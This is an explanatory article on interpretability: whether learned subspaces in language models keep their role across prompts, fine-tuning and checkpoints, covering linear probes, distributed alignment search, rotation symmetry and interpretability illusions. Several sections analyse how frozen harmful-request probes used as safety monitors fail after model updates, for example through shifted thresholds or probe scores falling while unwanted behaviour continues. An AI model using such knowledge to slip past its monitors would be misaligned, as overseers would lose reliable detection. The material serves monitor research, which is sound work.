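# Do learned subspaces in neural networks keep their role across prompts, fine-tuning and checkpoints?

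## What would make a subspace inside a network an interface?

A neural network computes its output in stages, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, have found that a small part of such a list often appears to carry one piece of information, such as where a name stood in a sentence or whether a user is asking for something harmful. That part would be an interface if it worked like a connection between two components of a program, a fixed place where one component puts a value and others read it. Some safety tools already depend on this. A monitor that checks one part of the list for signs of a harmful request works only as long as that part keeps carrying the same information under new prompts and in new versions of the model.

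### Activations, the residual stream and subspaces

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then alters these vectors. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, it has 4,096 entries.

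No layer overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that after two layers the activation is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

with h₀ the token's starting vector and a and m the outputs of the attention and MLP parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the same equation for any number of layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A later layer receives only the sum, never the separate terms.

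An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction in that space need not run along an axis. The dot product of an activation with a unit vector measures how far the activation extends in that vector's direction. A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a line, a plane, or something with more dimensions. Projecting an activation onto a plane keeps two numbers and discards the rest, so the claim that a plane carries a variable means that those two numbers are enough to recover it. This presupposes that the network represents the variable linearly, an assumption Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

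### What a software interface guarantees

The idea of an interface comes from software engineering. Its classic statement is Parnas (1972), *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, which compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints the rotations in alphabetical order. In the first design, the modules follow the processing steps and all work directly on the same tables in memory, where characters are packed four to a machine word. Changing the packing therefore requires changing every module. In the second design, only one module accesses the stored text directly. The others call functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r, so changing the packing requires changing only that module.

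Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision that is likely to change, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works. An engineer can then replace one side of the interface without re-reading the other, and can understand the system one module at a time. Parnas's own second design specified a particular order for the rotations, which no other module needed. He classed this as a design error because it ruled out implementations that would have worked.

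His most important remark for neural networks is that the two designs could be identical as running programs once assembled. The modules and their boundaries exist in the specifications that people use to understand and change the system, and the machine doesn't need them. A trained network exists only as a running program, since nobody wrote a specification from which training produced the weights. A researcher who finds what looks like an interface has therefore found a regularity in the running program, but hasn't yet shown that anything keeps it in place.

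### Why the residual stream looks like a set of interfaces

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers pass information through and that does no processing itself. A component "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which picks up the part of the stream in its row space and maps anything in its null space to zero. It "writes" by adding a vector, which lies in the subspace its output matrix can reach and stays in the stream until another component cancels it. Multiplying one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which directly measure how the first component acts on the second, however many layers separate them. If everything the first component writes lies in the second's null space, the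 product is zero and the two do not interact. Attention heads work in small subspaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so the stream has room for many heads that do not interact.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed such connections for whole models from their weights. For a writer with matrix W and a reader with matrix R the strength of the connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

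where ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix. C is 0 when the reader ignores everything the writer produces, and for randomly oriented matrices the average of C² is one divided by the width of the stream. Across seven models, 70–89% of head pairs lay far from that chance level, some strongly coupled and others turned away from each other. Wang then used the map to pick out a two-dimensional subspace whose deletion destroyed 82–96% of the capacity for induction (copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one) in six models. Two dimensions out of several hundred or several thousand is very little, and this is a causal result, whereas the map alone charts the connections that the weights permit and not the ones that a given prompt uses. An earlier paper, *Talking Heads*, had traced one such channel in detail and found a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 that earlier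 layers write and later layers read. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes the general point that a function can have a subspace to itself even when it has no neuron to itself.

An interface should also serve more than one operation. To test for this, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, stored a model's internal state after the opening of a prompt and only then chose what the model would do with it, such as comparing two items, inverting a relation, or running or checking a program step. They fitted several kinds of compact code to the model's responses, including a single code shared by all operations and a separate code for each. The shared code described new responses most compactly, beating the best alternative by 0.216 nats (a unit of information) in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 0.294 in Llama-3-8B. Blocking the paths that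 matched the code removed about 75% of the effect under study, against 15% for comparable control paths. Ma and colleagues also ran the method on 16 small transformers that they had built with known wiring. It identified 14 correctly, but in one case it reported a shared code where each operation had its own. These results support reuse in models whose weights stay fixed.

### What it lacks

No one has declared a contract for learned subspaces, but *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) describes what one would have to contain. For each meaning s that can cross the boundary, the contract specifies a set of valid vectors. The producing side must emit a vector from that set whenever the input has meaning s. The consuming side must give the right result for every vector in the set, and for every further computation that the contract permits. If both sides comply, they work together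 even when different people trained them at different times. Bagheri fixes the contract before training and tests the idea mostly on very small models.

An ordinary language model is trained first, and a researcher later infers from examples which vectors are valid. An experiment covers only the vectors someone tried, so it can't establish a rule for every valid vector. Training rewards the final output, so it can together change the component that writes a value and the components that read it, moving the value elsewhere without changing the output.

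The residual stream has no privileged coordinates. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by any rotation Q, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of Q, leaves the model's function unchanged because the two cancel. Each variable just lies in a new direction. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a 200-million-parameter model this way, after adjusting one normalisation step that depends slightly on the axes. The test loss, about 3.02 nats, changed by less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. In practice the axes are not quite arbitrary, since a few dozen of that model's 1,280 coordinates take extreme values. The researchers tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard optimisation algorithm, which adjusts each weight separately. But they also trained models in which every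 read and every write used its own random rotation, and those performed as well as the normal one. The special axes therefore seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need.

Finally, variables may have to share directions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for a great many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these to represent more features, meaning properties of the input, than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in small networks, for instance by fitting five features into two dimensions, and found that it appears when features are sparse, so that few are active at once. Features that share dimensions in this way interfere with each other. If two feature directions are 80° apart, a feature active at strength 1 has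 a component of about 0.17 along the other direction, so editing the first feature also shifts the second. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. If it holds there, a subspace that carries one variable will usually carry traces of others, and few subspaces will be private in the way that the storage module's tables were in Parnas's second design.

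### Three meanings of "stable"

People who call a subspace stable may mean that the model still uses the same directions, that the same information can still be read from them, or that the variable it encodes still has the same causal role. A variable keeps its causal role if the same inputs set it and the same outputs depend on it. Suppose a model's residual stream has two coordinates, x and y. An early layer sets x to 1 if a request is harmful and to 0 otherwise, and leaves y at 0. A later layer refuses the request when x is above one half. Now suppose further training produces one of three successor models.

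| Successor | What the early layer writes | What the later layer does | Same direction in use? | Harm still readable from x? | Does the harm signal still cause refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused axis | x = 1 if the request is in French | Replies in French when x is high | Yes | No | No |
| Idle signal | x = y = 1 if the request is harmful | Ignores both and answers everything | No, turned by 45° | Yes | No |
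| Rotated model | y = 1 if the request is harmful, x = 0 | Refuses when y is high | No, turned by 90° | No | Yes |

Each property is the only one to survive in one of the cases, assuming that French speakers make no more harmful requests than others. The rotated model keeps the role only if we identify a subspace by its function rather than its location. Anyone who claims that a subspace is stable should say which of the two they chose.

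Real models show milder forms of these cases. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a readable signal in a Gemma model for whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, and the signal held up on prompts outside those used to find it. Pushing the activations along its direction did not reliably change the model's risk choices. This resembles the idle signal, though within one unchanged model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured such a gap for a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The rotated model resembles a concern in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) that a probe's score can fall during fine-tuning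 because the representation drifts, while the unwanted behaviour continues.

Three kinds of change can test whether a subspace keeps its role. Changing the prompt leaves the weights and the directions each component can read fixed, but it changes which values the components write and which of them matter for the answer. Further fine-tuning changes the weights, but it starts from the old ones, so both versions begin in the same coordinates. Checkpoints are saved states of a single training run, and early ones may predate the structure. Wang found that the most strongly coupled pairs in the Pythia models appeared within the first thousand training steps, and that pairs that avoid each other appeared only later. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that information becomes readable before it becomes causal, so a subspace could appear fully formed when probed at a checkpoint where the model does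 not yet use it.

### An auditor with last year's detector

An auditor might train a probe on one model to detect harmful requests, then run it unchanged on the model's next release. If the probe raises few alarms, the auditor may conclude that few harmful requests are coming in. This conclusion depends on what Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, calls the preserved-representation assumption, which is that the new model represents harmfulness similarly enough to the old one for the probe to still separate harmful requests from safe ones. If the assumption fails, the lack of alarms is not evidence that harmful requests are rare. The assumption can hold even when the directions move. In the model families Tsatsos examined, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, and the old probes still separated the classes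 about as well as before.

It can also hold in part, which is harder to notice. A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, which the auditor chose on the old model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while the underlying model changed. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the usual measure of separation, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but the scale of their scores had shifted, and a contract would have kept that scale fixed.

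If both the ranking and the threshold hold, the auditor may also want to use the detector to predict the model's behavior, reasoning that the new release will refuse a request because it represents that request as harmful. This inference requires the subspace to have kept its causal role, which even a perfectly accurate detector would not show. On the idle-signal successor, for example, the old probe would correctly identify every harmful request, but the model would answer them all.

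## How are these subspaces found, and how are two models compared?

Researchers mostly find these subspaces with a linear probe, a difference between class means, or distributed alignment search (DAS). The first two need only activations and labels. DAS also runs the network with part of an activation replaced and checks whether the output changes as expected. The choice of method limits what a later comparison between two models can show.

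### Linear probes

To fit a probe, a researcher picks a layer, runs the model on labelled prompts and stores one activation x for each. Tsatsos, for instance, used 450 prompts labelled safe or unsafe and averaged the residual stream over the last eight tokens of each. The probe computes a score

s = w·x + b

and logistic regression, the usual fitting method, converts it into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the prompt is unsafe. Fitting adjusts w and b until these probabilities match the labels as well as possible, with a penalty that keeps w short. The direction of w is the subspace. If an activation moves at right angles to w, its score stays the same. Two probes together give a plane. In Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, one probe predicts the sine and another the cosine of an angle that stands for a number.

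The usual measure of success is again the AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A high AUC on new prompts shows that the activation correlates with the label, but the correlation may have a superficial cause, such as the wording of the prompts. Tsatsos therefore also fitted a classifier that used only spelling patterns in the prompt text. It reached 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes in four model families. On a second set of prompts from other sources, it reached 0.640 and the probes reached 0.669 to 0.840, so in one family the probe was hardly better than the text classifier. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) adds two more controls, a classifier based on prompt length and a probe fitted to random labels.

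Probes are usually linear because a more flexible classifier might compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activation. Even a linear probe that passes every control does not show that later layers use what it detects.

### The difference between class means

A simpler method averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The difference of means needs no optimisation, and projecting an activation onto v gives a score, as with a probe. The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the classes differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, while the same random noise enters both coordinates. The difference of means is (1, 0). A probe separates the classes better by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise, so it points along (1, −1), 45° away. Editing activations along the probe's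 direction therefore also changes the second coordinate, which by itself carries no information about the class.

The difference of means gives the distance and direction between the class averages, but not how much the classes overlap, which the AUC of the projected scores can measure. The direction also includes everything else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. If the unsafe prompts are longer, part of v represents length. As with a probe, the calculation doesn't use the model's output.

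### Distributed alignment search

DAS starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes two months after April. One hypothesis is that at some layer the model holds the starting month and the number of months as separate variables, and then combines them. If so, a subspace should hold the starting month, and replacing its value with the value from "six months after October" should make the model answer December, two months after October. The prompt the model is answering is called the base, and the prompt that supplies the replacement is called the source.

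Earlier patching methods replaced the values of whole neurons, which are single coordinates of the hidden state. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show why that can fail. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates them by 20°, adds the resulting coordinates and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. It computes "both inputs are 1" without error. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). If the first neuron held the first input, copying 0.60 into the base would produce "true", but the sum is only 1.54. Rotating the hidden values back by 20° before swapping the first coordinate gives the right answer for every pair of base and source, so the network holds the two inputs separately, but along directions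 that don't match any single neuron.

DAS learns that rotation. It uses an orthogonal matrix R, which satisfies RᵀR = I and so preserves all lengths and angles. The first k coordinates of the rotated activation are the candidate subspace. A patch rotates both activations, takes those k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back:

h* = Rᵀ(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, P₁ keeps the first k coordinates and P₀ keeps the others. If V is the matrix whose columns are the k directions, the same patch is

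h* = h_b + V(Vᵀh_s − Vᵀh_b)

For a single unit direction v this becomes h_b + (h_s·v − h_b·v)v. Take the base (3, 1), the source (1, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8):

- The base extends 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction.
- The source extends 1 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.6 along it.
- The patch adds the difference, 2, times the direction, which is (1.2, 1.6).
- The result is (4.2, 2.6).

The new activation has a component of 4.6 along the direction, like the source, and −1.8 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), like the base. There may be no prompt that produces this combination, and a large part of the dispute over patching is about this possibility.

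Training looks for the R whose patches have the predicted effect. For each pair of base b and source s, the hypothesised causal model supplies the answer that should follow if the variable Z took its value from the source. The loss is

L(R) = Σ CE(N with R patched from s, run on b; A with Z set from s, run on b)

where N is the network, A is the causal model and CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the patched network gives to the predicted answer. Gradient descent changes only R, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer, the token position and k by hand. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs for each task, all from prompts that the model answered correctly, and kept another 512 for testing.

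Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures the share of patched runs in which the network's answer matches the causal model's. For the starting month, an eight-dimensional subspace at layer 18 reached an IIA of 93.4%. Right after that layer's MLP, IIA fell by about 80 points, probably because the MLP combines the starting month with the number of months. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, DAS reached 100%, compared with 73% for the best alignment with groups of neurons.

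IIA needs a baseline because a patch that does nothing still counts as correct whenever the hypothesis predicts that the answer stays the same. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on whether a price lay between two bounds. With random rotations, the IIA was about 0.50 for some hypotheses and 0.60 for others. The model's accuracy on the task, which was 0.85 for Alpaca, also largely limits the IIA. With learned rotations, the IIA was 0.90 for the hypothesis that the model checks the price against the lower bound, and 0.86 for the hypothesis that it checks both bounds separately. It was only 0.70 and 0.72 for two other hypotheses, in which the model computes a midpoint or stores the interval as a whole. All four methods would solve the task perfectly, so their answers alone couldn't distinguish them.

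### Learning the dimension as well

Searching over k by hand is slow, since a 4,096-dimensional activation allows 4,096 choices. Boundless DAS, the method that Wu and colleagues introduced in the same work, makes the size of the subspace a learned quantity. For one variable it learns a boundary c between 0 and d, the width of the activation, and gives the i-th rotated coordinate a weight

mᵢ = sigmoid(i/β) × sigmoid((c − i)/β)

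The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weight is near 1 for coordinates well below the boundary and near 0 for those well above it. The patch then mixes the two activations:

h* = Rᵀ((1 − m) ∘ Rh_b + m ∘ Rh_s)

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. At first β is large and the boundary is soft, so gradient descent can move it. Training gradually lowers β until nearly every weight is 0 or 1, and for testing the researchers round the weights.

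In the successful Alpaca runs, the subspace found for each variable took up 5–10% of the activation's dimensions, or about 200 to 400. Feucht and colleagues needed far fewer, only eight or sixteen, in a model of the same width. The two figures don't conflict because the tasks differ, but neither directly measures how many dimensions a variable occupies. When a run finds no structure, the boundary shrinks to zero.

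### What control of the output leaves open

A high IIA shows that changing the subspace changes the answer in the predicted way, which neither a probe nor a difference of means can show. In the benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for locating causal variables and found that DAS did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to describe an activation as a sum of a few directions, did no better than single neurons. These results are strong evidence for supervised search, although DAS is trained on the same kind of success that the benchmark measures.

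A claim about a subspace's role covers only the interventions that someone tried. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that when interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, the causal model is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under those interventions.

The subspace may also hold something other than the variable in the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace for "the first word implies the second" reached an IIA of 100%. They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace, which split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace therefore held the identities of the two words and did not yet hold the relation between them.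 In the equality network, the subspace did hold the relation, and a second rotation could not split it in this way.

Finally, a search over millions of parameters can find subspaces that control a network's output even though training did not create them. Geiger and colleagues could raise the IIA of an untrained network, but only when its hidden layer was far larger than its input. On an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, the Boundless DAS search reached at most 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% on changed prompts. Alignment maps more flexible than a rotation make this problem much worse.

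### Why only related models share coordinates

Comparing directions between two models presupposes that the same coordinates mean the same thing in both. The 200-million-parameter model that Elhage and colleagues rotated shows that they need not, and the algebra behind it is short. Suppose a layer adds F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x) to the stream, where σ is any non-linear operation, including attention. Choose an orthogonal matrix Q, replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with QW_out, and feed the layer Qx in place of x. Then

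F′(Qx) = QW_out σ(W_in QᵀQx) = QF(x)

since QᵀQ = I. The stream after the layer is Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), the old stream rotated, so the argument repeats at the next layer. Multiplying the starting vectors by Q and the final output matrix by Qᵀ completes the change, and the model's outputs are the same for every input.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this for transformers that normalise activations only by their length, which a rotation preserves. Many older models also subtract the average of the coordinates, which depends on the axes, so one first has to move that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the short version of the argument used above.

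However, the rotation Q has moved every subspace. A probe direction w must become Qw to give the same output, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. In two dimensions, a quarter-turn takes (0.6, 0.8) to the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), so the old probe now measures something unrelated. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation typically leaves a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 0.016 between the old and new directions, which is an angle of 89°. Finding the same angle between the harmfulness directions of two unrelated models is therefore no evidence that they represent harmfulness differently.

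Nothing makes two models trained from different random weights end up in the same orientation. A fine-tuned model starts in its base model's orientation, and rotating the whole stream would take coordinated changes to every matrix without lowering the loss. So the coordinates usually stay comparable, though nothing guarantees it. One check is the cosine between the two models' activations for the same prompt. Tsatsos measured average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between base models and their distilled versions, which were trained further on a stronger model's output.

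Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible affine map relates the final activations of any two models of equal width that always give identical output scores. Such a map can stretch, shear and shift as well as rotate. It may change the angle between two directions, so even angles within one model partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A linear probe must be transformed along with the activations to keep working.

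Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), avoid this problem. CKA compares which inputs have similar activations in each model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that it would stay near 1 under a pure rotation, however far the cosine between activations fell. CKA is therefore suitable for testing whether two models arrange their inputs alike. An auditor with an old probe also needs the cosine, because the rotation would break the probe.

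### Angles between directions and between subspaces

The angle between two unit directions u and v in shared coordinates is arccos(u·v). Researchers commonly use it to compare the difference-of-means directions of a base model and its successor. A few coordinates with extreme values can dominate the result. With unscaled activations, Tsatsos's cosines for a single pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used to fit the directions. He therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate.

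Two subspaces have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. A floor and a wall share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°. To calculate the angles, let the columns of a matrix A be perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and define B the same way for the second. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of AᵀB, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its natural axes.

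Feucht and colleagues averaged these cosines to compare subspaces for different tasks, using 1,000 pairs of random subspaces as a baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, two random 16-dimensional subspaces have a typical cosine of √(16/4096) = 0.06, so even an average of 0.3 would be a large overlap.

Even a well-measured angle may matter little for a probe's performance, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for truthfulness from different subject areas in one model. The plain cosine between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in how well a probe worked outside its own area. A version weighted by the covariance Σ of the activations,

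uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv),

accounted for 98%. This quantity is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Two probes can have very different weights and still rank prompts alike if the difference lies where the activations barely vary.

### What a frozen direction loses when the representation turns

A simple case gives a sense of scale. Suppose that in the new model the two classes form round Gaussian clouds with the same spread σ in every direction, and their means lie a distance Δ apart along the unit vector u. An old unit direction w makes an angle θ with u. Projected onto w, the means lie

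w·(Δu) = Δ cos θ

apart. The spread is still σ, since a round cloud is equally wide from every side. The frozen direction therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation that the new model offers, which is 0.96 at 17° and 0.82 at 35°, the smallest and largest turns that Tsatsos found.

The effect on the AUC is smaller still. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe score has mean Δ cos θ and spread σ√2, so

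AUC = Φ(Δ cos θ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the classes are two spreads apart, the best direction has an AUC of 0.92. At 17° the frozen direction still has 0.91, and at 35° it has 0.88. Only at 90° does it drop to 0.5.

The share is relative to the new model's separation, which may exceed the old one. Suppose the difference between the means is (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 1.4) in its successor. The direction has turned by 35°, and the old probe keeps only 82% of the separation now available, but this is still a separation of 2, the same as before. Fine-tuning that adds a new component to a representation can thus produce a large angle without reducing the separation along the old probe. The formula also assumes round clouds, which real ones are not, so it is a reference point and the auditor still has to test the probe.

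### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe keeps the weights, coordinate scaling and threshold it learned from the old model. A refitted probe is trained on the new model's activations, using the same prompts and layer. If both rank new prompts equally well, the old direction still captures the information. If only the refitted probe works, the information is still there but the old direction no longer captures it. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer recover the information from that layer. However, a refitted probe may succeed by using a different cue, such as prompt length, so its success doesn't prove that the new model still represents the original variable.

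All of this concerns ranking, but a frozen threshold can fail even when the ranking holds, as it did for Shire and Kim. Suppose harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 and harmful prompts a mean of 2, both with a spread of 1, and any score above 1 triggers an alarm. Now suppose an update adds 1 to every score, for instance because fine-tuning has shifted all activations by the same vector.

| | Before the update | After the update |
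|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmless prompts | 0 | 1 |
| Mean score, harmful prompts | 2 | 3 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 16% | 50% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 84% | 98% |

The AUC depends only on which of two prompts scores higher, so shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change it. The threshold is still 1, which is now the middle of the harmless scores. Moving it to 2 would fully restore the old behaviour. Shire and Kim call this calibration-only damage, and diagnose it when refitting barely changes the AUC but the false-alarm rate is off target.

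Recalibration needs fewer labels than refitting because harmless prompts are enough to set a false-alarm rate. But they don't show how the scores of harmful prompts have changed. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts improved accuracy in many of the fine-tuned models and layers tested but worsened it in some.

### Patching with a frozen subspace

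Researchers can test whether a subspace has kept its causal role by repeating the DAS test without the search. They take the subspace from the old model, run the new model on a base and a source, replace the base run's values in that subspace with the source run's, and compute the IIA. Wu and colleagues used this frozen test within one model, changing the instructions in the prompt instead of the weights. The frozen subspace's IIA can be compared with that of a subspace refitted by running DAS on the new model, and with a baseline from random subspaces of the same dimension. Since the IIA depends on how well the model does the task, the pairs should come from prompts that both versions answer correctly.

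In the earlier example, harm controlled refusal through a coordinate x before training produced the three successor models. In the rotated model, patching the frozen coordinate x has no effect, but a new search finds y. In the idle-signal model, the old probe is still perfect, but patching x or y doesn't affect refusal, so a new search also fails. In the model that reuses x for French, patching x changes the output but not refusal. Frozen IIA is low in all three cases, so distinguishing them also requires the new search and the probe.

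A partial fall in the patch's effect is harder to interpret, because it can happen when either the components that write the variable or those that read it have become less aligned with the subspace. A frozen probe helps distinguish the two, because it depends only on what the model writes.

### How much two fits on one model differ

Suppose a researcher finds a 19° angle between the directions in two versions of a model. To tell whether this is drift, the researcher needs to know what angle the same procedure gives between two fits on an unchanged model, using different prompts for each. Those fits never agree exactly, because different prompts give different class means.

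For the difference of means, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) derives the expected agreement. Take n prompts per class, with independent noise of spread σ in each of d coordinates, and a true distance δ between the means. Split the prompts into two halves and fit a direction on each. The dot product of the two estimates averages δ², because their errors are independent. The squared length of each averages δ² + 4dσ²/n, because errors always add length. The expected cosine is approximately the ratio,

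δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nδ²/(dσ²)

Simulations of eleven settings matched the formula to within 0.0015. In the activations examined there, the classes lay at least 0.84 standard deviations apart per coordinate, so κ = 0.71n at the low end. With 100 prompts per class, the expected cosine is 0.95, an angle of 19°. With 25, it is 0.82, or 35°. Small samples can therefore produce the same angles that Tsatsos found between versions, even if the model has not changed.

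His angles are not mainly noise, however. When he repeated the measurement for the distilled models with a split-half correction, every cosine stayed within 0.03 of its uncorrected value. The classical correction divides the cosine between versions by the agreement within each. If the cosine between independent fits on two versions is 0.80, and two fits on either version alone agree at 0.95, the corrected value is 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. Using the same prompts for both versions, as many studies do, complicates the correction because the sampling errors are then partly shared, which makes the two directions look more alike than they are.

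The other two methods have no such formula. Tsatsos also compared the weights of probes fitted separately to base and distilled models and found cosines of only 0.67 to 0.77. But he had not measured how much two probes on the same model differ, so he treats these as lower bounds on agreement. DAS results also vary because gradient descent can stop at different solutions from different random starts. In the Boundless DAS experiments, Wu and colleagues ran three starts and reported the best. To judge whether a DAS subspace has drifted, one would need the subspaces from all three starts and the principal angles between them on the unchanged model.

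## Can patching a subspace work when the model does not use it?

A frozen patch can test whether a subspace has kept its role only if a successful patch shows that the subspace had that role originally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this does not always hold, because a patch can activate a path through the network that is inactive when the model runs normally, and still change the output exactly as predicted. The paper calls this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS dispute the name and part of the evidence, and one of their objections depends on an arithmetic detail that is worth checking.

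### How two idle directions combine into one that works

A patch along a direction v can change the output only if the base and source activations differ along v and later parts of the network respond to changes along v. If the activations don't differ along v, the patch replaces a value with itself. A direction that the model uses to carry a variable has both properties, but v can also get them by combining two directions that each supply one.

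One component is a causally disconnected direction, n. Moving the activation along n never changes the output, for example because n lies in the null space of every later matrix. Different inputs may still have different values along n. The other component is a dormant direction, r. All inputs of the kind under study have nearly the same value along r, so swapping those values does nothing, but some other value would change the output.

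Let n and r be perpendicular unit vectors and let v = (n + r)/√2. Suppose the source exceeds the base by δ along n and equals it along r. The two then differ by δ/√2 along v, and the patch adds

(δ/√2) v = (δ/2) n + (δ/2) r

The first term has no effect. The second pushes the activation along r, a direction in which it did not vary across the inputs, and this changes what the later layers compute. Patching along n or r alone would do nothing. Makelov and colleagues also prove that an equal mix of n and r has the strongest effect. At an angle α from n, the push along r is δ cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°.

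### A network with three hidden units

Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them into one output:

h = x w₁ and y = w₂·h, with w₁ = (1, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 2, 1)

The hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input using only the third unit. The first unit also holds x but is disconnected, because its outgoing weight is 0. The second unit is dormant, because it is always 0 but its outgoing weight of 2 means the output would change if it were not.

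Now take x as the base and x′ as the source, and patch along the mix of the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values become

h* = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. This is exactly what patching the third unit gives. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the possible patches are:

| What the patch replaces | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
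| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The mix of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching either the third unit or the mix would give an IIA of 100%. But the patch along the mix sets the second unit to 2, a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about such departures from a network's normal states.

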